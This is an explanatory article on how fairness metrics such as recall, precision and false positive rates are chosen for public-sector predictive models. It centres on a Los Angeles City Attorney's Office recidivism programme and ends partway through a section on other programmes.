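# How Data Scientists and Government Officials Choose Fairness Metrics Together

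## What is being negotiated: error measures, list sizes and thresholds

Public agencies use predictive models to decide whom to help, whom to supervise more closely and whom to investigate. They usually work from a ranked list. An agency may have the staff and money for only 100 places in a support programme, and many more people who could fill them. Data scientists train a model on past records to give each person a score, and the agency takes the 100 people with the highest scores. Some of those people would have been fine without a place, while others further down the list needed one.

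A fairness metric is a number that compares such mistakes across groups of people, for instance by race, sex or nationality. Researchers have defined dozens of these metrics, and the same list can be fair by one and unfair by another. Data scientists can rarely choose among them alone, because the choice depends on what the programme is for. One of the fullest records of such a choice comes from Los Angeles, where data scientists and the City Attorney's Office worked out a metric for a social-service programme for people with repeat misdemeanor cases.

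### Four kinds of result

An invented agency, for example, has 1,000 people on its books and a programme that can handle 100 of them. The model may therefore select 100 people, and this number is called the list size. The model predicts one recorded event, which data scientists call the label. In this example, the label is a new jail booking within a year. A year later, 200 of the 1,000 people have had a booking, and 70 of those 200 were on the list.

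| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Not selected | 130 | 770 | 900 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The measures that agencies argue about all come from dividing one of these counts by another.

| Measure | What it gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the whole group with the outcome | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Precision | Of the people selected, the share with the outcome | 70 / 100 = 70% |
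| False discovery rate | Of the people selected, the share wrongly selected | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Recall | Of the people with the outcome, the share selected | 70 / 200 = 35% |
| False positive rate | Of the people without the outcome, the share wrongly selected | 30 / 800 = 3.75% |
| False positive share | Wrongly selected people as a share of the whole group | 30 / 1,000 = 3% |
| False omission rate | Of the people not selected, the share with the outcome | 130 / 900 = 14.4% |

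Three rows of this table have the same 30 people in the numerator and differ only in the denominator. The false discovery rate is how often a selection wastes an investigator's time. The false positive rate is closer to what an innocent person wants to know, which is their chance of being selected. The false positive share divides the wrong selections by everyone in the group, guilty or not. Amsterdam chose this last measure for a welfare model, as the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports explains in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

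Recall is also called "sensitivity" or the "true positive rate", and the false negative rate is 100% minus recall, here 65%. Precision is also called "positive predictive value". "Positive" means only that a person has the outcome being predicted, which is often a bad one. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, calls this a frequent source of confusion.

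The table leaves out plain accuracy because a model can score well on it without helping anyone. The model here is right about 840 of 1,000 people, or 84%, but a model that selected nobody would still be right about 800. In *Aequitas*, a paper on their toolkit for checking models for bias, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) observe that public projects are mostly concerned with precision among the people at the top of the ranking, because the agency can act on nobody else.

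### What the list size and the threshold do

The agency selects everyone who scores at or above a threshold, which in the example is the hundredth person's score. Suppose the agency finds money for 200 places, and the next 100 people in the ranking include 50 with the outcome, fewer than the 70 in the first 100, as expected if the ranking works. The list now holds 120 correct selections and 80 wrong ones. Recall has risen from 35% to 60%, precision has fallen from 70% to 60%, and the false positive rate has risen from 3.75% to 10%. A data scientist can tabulate this trade-off for every possible threshold.

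However good the model, recall cannot exceed the list size divided by the number of people with the outcome. With 100 places and 200 people with the outcome, even a perfect model reaches only 50%. The imperfect model with 200 places reached 60%, so in this example funding more places raised recall more than perfect prediction could have. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) formally compares the value of more screening capacity with that of a better model, and concludes from both the mathematics and a real case that prediction is not always the most important piece. In Los Angeles, Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020) report in *Case Study*, there were 150 places and 18,374 people with the outcome, which limited recall to 0.8%.

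Very short lists also make some measures useless for comparing groups. If the invented agency had five places, its false omission rate would be between 19.6% and 20.1% no matter whom it picked. This is roughly the base rate, so a gap between two groups would reflect their different base rates rather than the model's performance.

Recall equals precision times the list size, divided by the number of people with the outcome. Once the list size and the population are fixed, overall precision and overall recall therefore rise and fall together. An agency with 100 places does not have to trade one against the other, but it can still decide how to divide those places among groups.

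When no budget fixes the list size, the threshold can come from an error-cost ratio, which is how many times worse the agency considers a missed case than a wrong selection. If this ratio is *c* and a person's score means they have a probability *r* of having the outcome, leaving them out has an expected cost of *c* × *r*, and selecting them has an expected cost of 1 − *r*. Selecting them is therefore better when *r* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 20% if a missed case is four times worse. It depends only on the ratio, not on the absolute costs. No dataset contains this ratio, and estimates of it vary widely. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, mentions estimates for reoffending from 2.6 to upwards of 15, which would put the threshold anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. When a budget fixes the list size,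 it also sets the threshold, so the agency accepts whatever ratio that threshold implies without having to consider it.

### Whom each mistake harms

An assistive programme selects people to benefit them, for example with social services. An enforcement programme imposes a burden on the people it selects, such as an investigation or stricter supervision. Saleiro and colleagues give examples of both from one policy field. A city can use a model to offer housing assistance to people at risk of homelessness, or to send inspectors whose visits may lead to fines and repair bills.

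The same table of counts calls for different metrics in the two settings. If the 100 places are offers of help, the 30 people wrongly selected receive attention they did not need, which takes staff time but does them little harm. The greater harm falls on the 130 people missed, so an assistive programme looks mainly at recall or the false omission rate. If the 100 places are fraud investigations, 30 people are investigated without cause, and the agency should look at the false discovery rate, the false positive rate or the false positive share. The harm is even clearer in detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended.

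A common fairness rule for assistive programmes is equal recall, which means selecting the same share of the people with the outcome in each group. If one group has twice as many people with the outcome as another, it gets twice as many correct selections, so equal recall does not guarantee each group the same number of places.

Data scientists and policymakers who tried early versions of Saleiro and colleagues' toolkit both complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which one fitted their problem. The team then worked with policymakers to design the "Fairness Tree", a decision diagram that applies the distinction by having users say whether the intervention will help people or hurt them. Officials can answer that question more easily than whether to equalise false negatives or false positives, and it addresses much the same issue.

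But this is a judgement about the programme, and it can be wrong. *Context matters*, a guide to predictive analytics in services, warns that extra "services" can burden the people who receive them and that being singled out can stigmatise them. Rodolfa and colleagues treat the benefit of their own programme as an assumption that needs regular testing. Some programmes can both help and burden the people they select. One police department used a model to pick out officers for training, counselling or other intervention before something went wrong, and Saleiro and colleagues examined both the officers it wrongly selected and those it missed.

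### Why the measures conflict

In general, nobody can make all the measures equal across groups, so the choice is unavoidable. The derivation is short enough to give in full.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Then *pN* of them have the outcome, and the model rightly selects recall × *pN*. For every right selection there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones; at a precision of 60%, that is two wrong for every three right. Multiplying gives the number of wrong selections, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

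FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

Chouldechova published this identity with one minus the false negative rate instead of recall. It holds for any list, including one a caseworker draws up by hand.

Suppose a model has a precision and a recall of 0.6 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. Group B's figures are the same as the invented agency's after it expanded to 200 places.

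| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 400 | 200 |
| Selected | 400 | 200 |
| Rightly selected | 240 | 120 |
| Wrongly selected | 160 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 160 / 600 = 26.7% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| False positive share | 16% | 8% |
| False omission rate | 160 / 600 = 26.7% | 80 / 800 = 10% |

By precision and recall the model treats the groups identically. Yet a person in group A without the outcome is 2.7 times as likely to be wrongly selected as such a person in group B. The whole difference comes from *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds of the outcome, which are 0.67 in group A and 0.25 in group B. (The false omission rates match the false positive rates only because each group here has as many places as people with the outcome.)

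In theory, an agency can equalise any two of precision, recall and the false positive rate across groups if it lets the third differ. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes this point for equal recall with equal precision, and Chouldechova lists all the combinations. The consequences vary a great deal. If the agency lowered group A's false positive rate to 10% while keeping its precision at 60%, recall in group A would have to fall to 22.5%, and the model would miss 310 people instead of 160. The agency could instead keep recall at 60% in both groups and let group B's false positive rate rise to 26.7%. Precision in group B would then drop to 36%, so nearly two in three selections would be wrong. The first option looks absurd for a programme that offers help, though somebody might defend it for one that detains people.

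This arithmetic explains the best-known dispute in the field. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. It found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed the score, replied that precision was similar for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among black defendants and 39% among white defendants, and when the rates differ that much, a score with similar precision for both groups must have different error rates. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates while keeping precision unchanged would have raised the false negative rate for black defendants to around 70%.

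Precision, recall and the false positive rate cannot all be equal across groups if the base rates differ and the model makes at least one wrong selection and at least one right one. *Classification* proves its version of the result under the condition of at least one wrong selection. People often state the condition loosely, but it is not enough for the model to be imperfect. A model that found only 30% of the people with the outcome in each group, but never selected anyone wrongly, would have equal precision (100%), equal recall (30%) and equal false positive rates (zero). Every real programme makes both right and wrong selections, so it faces the conflict whenever base rates differ.

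Real models seldom start from equal precision and recall. Data scientists often aim for calibration, which means that of the people with a score of 30%, about 30% have the outcome, in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, explain that a calibrated score and a common threshold do not guarantee equal precision, because precision is an average over everybody above the threshold, and one group may have more people far above it than another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score, base rates of 50% and 30%, and a common threshold of 50%. Precision is fairly close, at 73% and 69%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the model misses 28% of the people with the outcome in the first group and 53% in the second. A seemingly neutral single threshold therefore exposes the group with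 the higher base rate to more wrong selections and misses a larger share of the other group's cases. Whether that favours or harms a group depends on whether selection is a benefit.

The usual remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group. Lowering a group's threshold raises its recall, so an analyst can adjust the thresholds until recall is equal across groups. The standard objection is that this procedure openly uses group membership.

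### How close to equal is possible

The identity rules out exact equality, but several measures can still be close to equal, and few agencies need a difference of exactly zero. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) counts the combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate that two groups could have under different tolerances. It finds many workable combinations when the tolerance is five percentage points and the base rates are less than 20 points apart. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a finished model's decisions to bring several conflicting measures near equality at once, with little loss of performance. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, since a better model can also shrink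 several gaps together.

How much this should reassure an agency depends on how it measures "close". Suppose the model in the two-group example improves until precision is 90% in both groups, with recall still at 60%. The false positive rates fall to 4.4% and 1.7%, and the gap between them shrinks from 16.7 points to 2.8, well inside a five-point tolerance. The ratio between the two rates is still 2.7, because it equals the ratio of the odds, and raising precision equally in both groups does not change it. Bell and colleagues measure differences, while the toolkit of Saleiro and colleagues measures ratios. The improved model would still fail the toolkit's test with the tolerance set at the "80% rule", which requires a group's rate to be between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of a reference group.

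Bell and colleagues also searched for suitable lists in five real datasets. They found one at every list size for employment by sex in New York census data, where the base rates were 44% and 49%, but at no list size for results by sex in a Ukrainian-language exam, where the base rates were 4% and 11%. The gaps are similar in percentage points, but a difference of a few points hardly changes the odds near 50% and more than doubles them near 5%. Shorter lists tended to help, since precision is higher at the top of a ranking. Because the researchers searched with everybody's outcome known, they established only that a suitable list exists, not whether a model could find it beforehand, when an agency has to choose.

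### Who answers which question

Data scientists can use the data to answer some of the questions raised so far, such as what the base rate is in each group, how many people the programme would miss at a given threshold, and how much precision it would lose by equalising recall across groups. Two competent teams with the same records should roughly agree on the answers.

Other decisions belong to the people responsible for the programme, including the managers who run it, the lawyers who know which distinctions the law forbids, and whoever controls the budget. They must decide which error is worse and by how much, whether to compare groups by race, sex, age or combinations of these, and how many places there should be. After laying out several options for Los Angeles, Rodolfa and colleagues describe the choice among them as "fundamentally one of policy and judgment". Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness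 in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, likewise treats the choice of definition as a value judgment that no algorithm makes.

The division is less clear in practice. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) says that people often mistake fairness for a purely technical problem, and that developers make many small, often implicit decisions while building a model. A developer who accepts the software's default threshold of 50% treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, probably without noticing. Saleiro and colleagues found that the main barrier was a lack of sustained contact between data scientists, who had no tradition of studying the consequences of biased models, and policymakers, who were not equipped to make specific design decisions.

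The answers also constrain each other, so the two sides have good reason to talk more than once. Bell and colleagues show that if officials compare black women, white women, black men and white men instead of just women and men, the largest gap in base rates will be at least as big and usually bigger. This makes near-equality harder to reach. Officials can hardly be expected to know that, and data scientists have no authority to choose the coarser grouping just because it gives better results.

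### What the label records

The label in the table's outcome column may differ from the outcome the agency cares about, though everything above treats the two as the same. An agency may want to know who will commit another offence, but its records show only who was arrested or booked again. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Many people recorded as not reoffending may well have reoffended.

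If the police missed everyone at the same rate, the comparison between groups might still be valid. Suppose instead that 300 people in each of two groups of 1,000 reoffend, and that the police catch 200 of them in one neighbourhood and 100 in the other. The recorded base rates are 20% and 10%. The groups behave the same way, but the identity now makes their measured error rates differ, and analysts will report a conflict between fairness measures that results from the patrol pattern. Some of the people who count as wrongly selected in the second group did reoffend, and nobody can tell which ones. Equal recall on such a label means equal success at finding people whom the police went on to catch. *Classification* concludes that in the worst cases, where the people involved cannot agree on an adequate target for the model, the right course may be to suspend its use.

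## Los Angeles: attorneys and data scientists choose recall as the fairness measure

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office prosecutes the city's misdemeanors, from assault and drunk driving to trespassing and drug possession. In 2014 California voters passed Proposition 47, which turned many felonies into misdemeanors, and City Attorney Mike Feuer began looking for an alternative to repeatedly charging the same people. Few of them went to jail, according to the Los Angeles Times column *A Los Angeles prosecutor tries to keep addicts out of court* (2020), and they mostly came away with a longer record. The office set up a Recidivism Reduction and Drug Diversion unit (R2D2), led by the prosecutor Jamie Larson.

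The unit wanted to resolve some of these cases through social services. A prosecutor can divert a defendant from court, offer a plea on the condition that they use services, or delay the sentence while they do. Each option requires someone to find out what services the person needs and who can provide them. A prosecutor with a full caseload has little time to do this when a new case arrives, and may not know that the office has handled the same person's cases before. The unit therefore planned to prepare service plans in advance for the people most likely to return, up to its capacity of 150 people.

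To find those 150 people, the unit worked with a team from the University of Chicago's Center for Data Science and Public Policy, led by Rayid Ghani. The two groups describe the work in a case study by Rodolfa and colleagues, which Larson coauthored.

### The records and the ranking

The office's records ran from 1995 to 2017 and had no common identifier linking a person's cases. The team therefore used probabilistic matching, which compares details such as names and dates of birth to estimate how likely two records are to describe the same person.

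If the software fails to join two records for the same person, a repeat defendant appears as two people with short histories, and neither ranks as high as the real person would. Such failures are probably more common among people whose paperwork is in disorder. The Los Angeles Times reported that the unit's outreach workers met a man who had no driver's licence or Social Security card and whose birth certificate had no first name on it. Many homeless clients distrust any document that asks for a true name and date of birth, according to *Outreach in South LA Ramps Up With Prop 47 Grant*, a profile by BSCC, the state board that funded the outreach. If matching fails more often for one group, fairness measures computed afterwards will not show it.

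The team's label was any new booking or case within the next six months. The City Attorney's Office decides which cases to file, so the label reflects its decisions as well as those of the police. Movva (2021), in *Fairness Deconstructed*, argues that much of the research on fair algorithms fails to account for such problems in the underlying crime data. Los Angeles had a further problem because another of the unit's programmes let police refer people arrested for drug possession to services instead of booking them, and no charge followed. This lowers the recorded rate of bookings and cases even if nobody behaves differently. The label might be adequate for choosing whom to help, but it would be a poor test of whether the help had worked.

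Saleiro and colleagues audited what is almost certainly the same project and describe the modelling in more detail. They don't name the city, but the list of 150, the six-month window, the base rate and the precision all match. The team derived more than 3,000 variables from the records and built several hundred models. They tested each model by training it on all the data before a given date, predicting the next six months, then moving the date forward six months and repeating the process. They chose the model based on its precision among the top 150.

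Rodolfa and colleagues report that 18,374 of the 415,614 people they ranked, or 4.4%, had a new booking or case. Of the 150 people their model ranked highest, 109 did, a precision of 72.7%. A random draw of 150 people would have included about seven. The office's existing rule of thumb, which ranked people by how often they had recently come into contact with the system, had a precision of 43%, or about 65 people in 150. On later data, 104 of the model's top 150 had a new booking or case.

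### How the team arrived at recall

Rodolfa and colleagues present the choice of fairness metric as a decision tree, much like the Fairness Tree in the Aequitas toolkit. Because the unit intended its plans to help people, the team set aside the measures based on false positives. If someone had a plan waiting and then stayed out of trouble, the office would have spent some staff time, but on this reasoning the person would have lost nothing.

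That left the false omission rate and recall, which both concern the people a programme misses. With 150 places for more than 400,000 people, the two measures behave very differently. The table compares the model's list with the worst and best possible lists of the same length.

| | Every selection wrong | The model | Every selection right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly selected | 0 | 109 | 150 |
| Precision | 0% | 72.7% | 100% |
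| Recall | 0% | 0.59% | 0.82% |
| False negative rate | 100% | 99.41% | 99.18% |
| False omission rate | 4.42% | 4.40% | 4.39% |

The false omission rate hardly depends on who is selected, as is usual with very short lists. The model left off 415,464 people, of whom 18,265 had the outcome, and replacing all 150 people it selected would change the rate by less than four hundredths of a percentage point. The rate also hardly changes within each racial group, so no choice of list could make the groups' rates equal.

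Recall is very low on even the best list. To reach half of the 18,374 people with the outcome, the unit would have needed at least 9,187 places. But recall still varies a great deal between groups in relative terms. If 1% of the Black people who return to the system had a plan waiting and only 0.5% of the Hispanic people who return did, the Black people would be twice as likely to get help, and the unit could change that by choosing a different list. Researchers call equal recall across groups "equality of opportunity".

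### An earlier audit that chose differently

Saleiro and colleagues, whose paper shares authors with the case study, had already audited the project's model with Aequitas. They chose the false omission rate and rejected the false negative rate, which they considered inappropriate for a list of 150 out of about 400,000 people. The false negative rate is 100% minus recall, so their decision seems to contradict the case study's choice of recall.

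Most of the contradiction comes from the toolkit's use of ratios. A user uploads each person's score or selection, recorded outcome, and attributes such as race and sex. The software then divides each group's rate by that of a reference group. Suppose recall is 1% in one group and 0.2% in another, a fivefold gap. The false negative rates are then 99% and 99.8%, a ratio so close to one that the groups pass any reasonable test. The team was right to reject a ratio of false negative rates for such a short list, but a ratio of recalls would have worked.

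The audit's results show the defect already described in the false omission rate. Saleiro and colleagues found a rate of 5.6% for African Americans, 4.4% for Hispanics and 3.5% for whites, and concluded that the model was biased against the first two groups. But these rates are within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the groups' base rates. The unit would have had to correctly select almost 2,000 African Americans to bring their rate down to that of whites, and the programme had only 150 places.

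The same audit suggests the opposite for recall. The model selected 0.055% of African Americans and 0.028% of whites. The paper's text does not give precision by race, but if it was about equal in the two groups, recall was proportional to the selected share divided by the base rate. African Americans with the outcome would then have been about 1.2 times as likely as whites with the outcome to be on the list.

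| | African American | White | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False omission rate | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.6 |
| Share of the group selected | 0.055% | 0.028% | 2.0 |
| Selected share ÷ false omission rate | 0.0098 | 0.0080 | 1.2 |

The reversal is larger for age. People aged 18 to 25 had the worst false omission rate, at 6%, compared with 3% for people aged 36 to 55. But people under 35 filled 82% of the list, and the model selected them at five times the rate of people aged 36 to 45. Under the same assumption about precision, their recall was about two and a half to three times as high. An official who acted on the audit would have shifted even more places to young people. The team later gave the office options that balanced recall by race and ethnicity, where the gap was smaller. Putting race first was also a choice, though there may be good reasons for it in a criminal justice programme.

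Saleiro and colleagues also report that the office's existing rule of thumb was more biased than the model on both the false omission rate and the false discovery rate, but they leave out the detailed figures. The claim about the false omission rate can hardly mean much, because with 150 places any two methods will give nearly the same value. The comparison of false discovery rates could be informative, because those rates do depend on who is on the list.

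### How the algorithm balances recall

The team addressed fairness after training the model, by changing how far down each group's ranking the list would reach without changing the scores. The procedure uses data from a past period for which the outcomes are known.

In an invented example, group A has ten people with the outcome and group B has five. The analyst ranks each group separately by score and, at each rank, records the share of the group's cases that a list ending there would include.

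| A: score | Outcome | A's recall so far | B: score | Outcome | B's recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 10% | 0.84 | yes | 20% |
| 0.92 | yes | 20% | 0.78 | no | 20% |
| 0.90 | no | 20% | 0.75 | yes | 40% |
| 0.88 | yes | 30% | 0.70 | no | 40% |
| 0.85 | yes | 40% | 0.66 | no | 40% |

With five places and a single threshold, all five places go to group A. Four of the five selections are correct, and recall is 40% in A and zero in B. To balance recall, the analyst merges the two groups in order of "recall so far" instead of score and takes the first five people, who are the top three from A and the top two from B. Recall is now 20% in both groups, the thresholds are 0.90 for A and 0.78 for B, and three of the five selections are correct.

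In effect, the analyst keeps adding people from whichever group has the lowest recall until the places run out. The procedure is quick and needs no retraining, but it uses each person's race, which raises a legal question in the United States.

When the unit draws up a real list, nobody knows who will be booked in the next six months, so it also has to use thresholds or group sizes from an earlier period. If the groups' base rates have changed since then, or the model has become better at ranking one group than another, recall will no longer be exactly equal across groups.

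In the invented example, balancing reduced the number of correct selections from four to three. The loss in Los Angeles was proportionally much smaller. On a list of 150, equal recall lowered precision from 72.7% to 70.7%, or from 109 correct selections to 106. This is probably because balancing only swaps people near the thresholds. It replaces the lowest-ranked selections in one group with the next in line in another, and in a ranking of 415,614 people both probably have a similar chance of returning. Later studies of other programmes tested whether such a small loss is typical.

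### The options put to the office

Rodolfa and colleagues laid out options that kept the list at 150 people or expanded it to 218 or 228. Some options aimed for equal recall across groups, and others for recall in proportion to each group's base rate.

Because the list was fixed at 150 places, equalising recall meant including more Hispanic people and fewer Black people. This was awkward for a programme intended to reduce racial disparities in criminal justice, since the audit's figures suggest that Black people had the highest rate of new bookings and cases of the three groups. A longer list can avoid this problem because the unit can add people from the groups with lower recall without removing anyone. But adding 68 or 78 plans would mean 45% or 52% more work, and the office would have to find the staff and service providers for it.

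Equal and proportional recall serve different aims. Suppose the help prevents the same fraction of new bookings among the people it reaches in every group. Under equal recall, each group's rate of new bookings falls by the same percentage, so a rate that was 1.6 times another group's before the programme is still 1.6 times as high afterwards. Under proportional recall, the group with the higher rate sees a larger percentage fall, and the ratio shrinks. An office that wants to treat people with the same need alike has reason to prefer equal recall, while one that wants to narrow the gap between groups should prefer proportional recall.

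The proportional rule is a stronger intervention than its name suggests. A group's correct selections per head equal its recall times its base rate, so if recall is itself proportional to the base rate, they rise with the square of the base rate. In the audit, the base rates were 5.6% for African Americans and 3.5% for whites. Equal recall would therefore give African Americans 1.6 times as many correct selections per head as whites, and proportional recall about 2.6 times as many. The unadjusted model selected African Americans at about twice the white rate. If the final model was similar, the office could not treat the unadjusted list as a neutral starting point, because equal recall would give African Americans fewer places than that list and proportional recall would give them more.

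Squaring the base rate magnifies any error in it. If police book people in one neighbourhood more readily than people who behave the same way elsewhere, the proportional rule turns the extra bookings into a disproportionately large number of extra places on the list. This could be defended as compensation if being on the list benefits people.

At this scale, neither rule could have reduced disparities across the city much. If the unit had kept all 109 correctly selected people out of the system, the overall rate of new bookings and cases would have fallen from 4.42% to 4.39%. The choice of rule mattered mainly for the few people who would gain or lose a place, and as a precedent for a larger programme.

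### How stable are the figures?

The unbalanced list had 109 correct selections and the balanced list had 106, a difference of three people. For a list of 150 with a precision of 72.7%, the 95% margin from chance alone is about seven percentage points either way, and the drop from 109 to 104 on later data is well within that margin. The comparison between the balanced and unbalanced lists is less noisy than the margin suggests, because they presumably share most of their members. Still, a difference of three people in one period is too small to establish whether balancing usually lowers precision by two points, five points or not at all, though the result does make a very large loss unlikely.

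Recall by group is estimated from even smaller numbers. In the audit, whites made up 10% of the list, or about 15 people. At the overall precision, about 11 of them were correct selections, compared with about 36 African Americans. The ratio between the two groups' recalls, 1.2, has a 95% interval from roughly 0.6 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with a model that strongly favoured either group. If the unit balanced recall exactly on one six-month period, it would fit its thresholds partly to noise and could easily find the groups out of balance six months later. Averaging over several past periods or using a longer list would help.

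### Does a place on the list help?

The decision tree led to recall because the team assumed that selection benefits people and that a wrong selection does them no harm. Saleiro and colleagues state the second assumption outright but offer no evidence for it. It is more plausible here than in most programmes, because if the unit uses a plan only when a new case arrives, people who stay out of trouble never hear from the prosecutor. The office bears the waste from unused plans, which made up 41 of 150 in the first test.

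This changes if the list serves other purposes. A prosecutor who sees that a defendant was on a list of likely repeat offenders might charge them more severely or resist releasing them. If outreach workers used the list, a team directed by a prosecutor's office would approach people because a model had predicted they would reoffend. BSCC reports that the people this unit works with mostly distrust authority, and that it often takes several visits before they will sign a waiver.

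The people certain to be affected by the plans are those whom the model selects correctly, and none of the error measures covers what happens to them. A plea that depends on treatment can help someone who completes the treatment but hurt someone who does not. In another diversion programme run by the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, participants who fail to meet their obligations return to ordinary prosecution, according to the office's *Criminal Justice* page. If completion rates differ by race, equal recall could lead to unequal benefits.

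Research only partly supports the assumption that diversion helps. According to the historical review in *A Multisite Evaluation of Prosecutor-Led Pretrial Diversion*, the United States had more than 200 diversion programmes by 1977, and as evaluations grew more rigorous, they tended to find no effect or a negative effect on convictions, reoffending and costs. Two recent results look far better, but neither isolates the effect of the help, because people who complete a programme probably had better prospects to begin with. LAist reported that 91% of 669 graduates of Los Angeles County's Rapid Diversion Program had no new criminal case. *Jail Diversion for Persons with Serious Mental Illness* (Gill and Murphy, 2017) found fewer rearrests among people who completed a programme run by a county prosecutor than among those who dropped out.

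*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) had a better comparison, because in the Massachusetts county it covered, chance largely determined which prosecutor handled a defendant's first hearing, and some prosecutors dropped more cases than others. Defendants whose nonviolent misdemeanor cases were dropped because they happened to get a more lenient prosecutor were much less likely to face a new complaint over the next two years. The law professor David Sklansky told Law360 that the study supports the idea that some misdemeanor prosecutions are counterproductive. The finding is encouraging for an office that wants to prosecute less, though the study tested dropping cases rather than providing services. The effect was also largest among first-time defendants, most of whom will rank low in a model designed to identify people who repeatedly return to the justice system.

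Choosing recall leaves a gap, because recall counts the people who will return to the system, whereas the office presumably wants to reach those whose future a plan would change. Some people will return whatever anyone offers them, and others might need only a little help to stay out. Larson seems to have had something like this in mind when she described another of the unit's programmes to the Los Angeles Times. The metric that interested her most was whether people were using social services they would not otherwise have reached. The model's label cannot measure that, and equal recall on the label does not guarantee it.

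The programme she was describing, LA DOOR, sends a team of case managers and health workers to five places in the city, one each weekday. Labriola, Sobol and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation and Outcome Evaluation of LA DOOR*, followed 1,102 people who enrolled between January 2020 and February 2023. Their results show that people selected for a programme may not get the help they need. Of the clients who needed each service, 46% got housing services, 36% mental health services and 32% treatment for substance use. The programme's own housing did not accept people with any previous gun or arson charge or a recent violent one, which excluded some of the people with the most serious records. The service plans for the list of 150 may have worked differently, but they would have relied on the same city's supply of beds and treatment places.

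LA DOOR's effect on reoffending is also unknown. Five percent of clients had a new conviction within 12 months, but the evaluators had no arrest data and no comparison group. They judged that the programme was not collecting adequate information on recidivism.

### Who took part in the choice

Rodolfa and colleagues say little about the conversations behind these decisions. They report in one passage that the data scientists and the office discussed what the metrics meant, the limits of the data, the available resources and the programme's goals. The passage leaves out who argued for what, whether anyone in the office resisted the use of race, and which explanations the attorneys found hard to follow. The decision tree shows the finished reasoning, and the earlier audit suggests that the team needed more than one attempt to reach it.

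The topics make sense because each side knew things the other needed. The attorneys knew that the plans were offers of help and that the unit could manage 150 of them. The data scientists knew that the false omission rate is useless for a list this short, and they could calculate how many correct selections each fairness rule would lose and how many extra places it would need. An attorney does not need to understand the algorithm to decide whether equal recall is worth three fewer correct selections. It is less clear whether the attorneys would have settled on recall without the data scientists' tree to guide them.

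The account mentions no defendants or former defendants in these discussions. Their views were relevant even to a technical choice about a list meant to help them, because the choice depended on the claim that selection helps and that a mistaken selection is harmless. People who have been through the system can judge better than attorneys or data scientists whether an offer from a prosecutor feels like help. They might also have had views on equal versus proportional recall, or on whether to compare groups by race at all when the model favoured the young so heavily.

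The same unit had consulted such people on other matters, so it could have asked people it already knew. It designed LA DOOR using surveys and focus groups that included people with past or current cases, Labriola and colleagues report, and the programme's advisory committee has formerly justice-involved members. Los Angeles County went further by bringing formerly incarcerated consultants into its policy making on health and social services, which *Leveraging lived experience* examines.

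### What became of the list

In January 2020, Rodolfa and colleagues wrote that the office was implementing the system internally and exploring how to deploy it. The following month, Ghani (2020) described the project to Congress as recent preliminary work. All the results in the case study come from past records, which the team used to measure how well the model would have predicted new bookings and cases. The team does not report any effects on people's lives.

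There is no public sign that the unit later used the list. The programmes it is known for choose people in other ways. LA DOOR's clients met the team on its weekly rounds, walked in, heard about the programme from someone or, in a few cases, were referred by police after an arrest. In June 2021 the office joined a county diversion scheme that selects people at arrest by type of offence, according to LAPD's *Alternatives to Incarceration* (2021). In its application to extend LA DOOR for 2023 to 2026, the office promised to serve at least 850 people in the areas of Central and South Los Angeles with the greatest need (City of Los Angeles, 2022).

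The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office still credits the unit with LA DOOR and several other projects, but doesn't mention a predictive model in its description of its criminal justice programmes. The pandemic may have contributed, as arrests for the drug offences that qualified for diversion fell sharply, and Feuer has since left office. Neither the office nor the Chicago team seems to have explained publicly what happened to the list or which option the office preferred.

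## Johnson County and other programmes: does the Los Angeles result hold elsewhere?

In Los Angeles, balancing recall across racial and ethnic groups meant losing three of 109 correct selections. That result came from one list of 150 people, which the City Attorney's Office may never have used. Some of the same researchers later tested whether making a list fairer usually loses so few correct selections. They also ran a randomised trial in Kansas to find out whether contacting the people on such a list helps them. These questions need separate answers because even an accurate and fair list can lead to an offer that makes no difference.

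### Balancing recall in four settings

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani applied the Los Angeles method to four more problems. Three came from work with public agencies. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a charity that lets people fund classroom projects, and imagined a programme to help projects at risk of missing their funding target.

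| Setting | Predicted outcome | List size | Base rate | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas: mental health outreach | New jail booking within a year | 500 | 12% | Race and ethnicity |
| San Jose, California: housing inspections | Serious violation within a year | 500 | 43% | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
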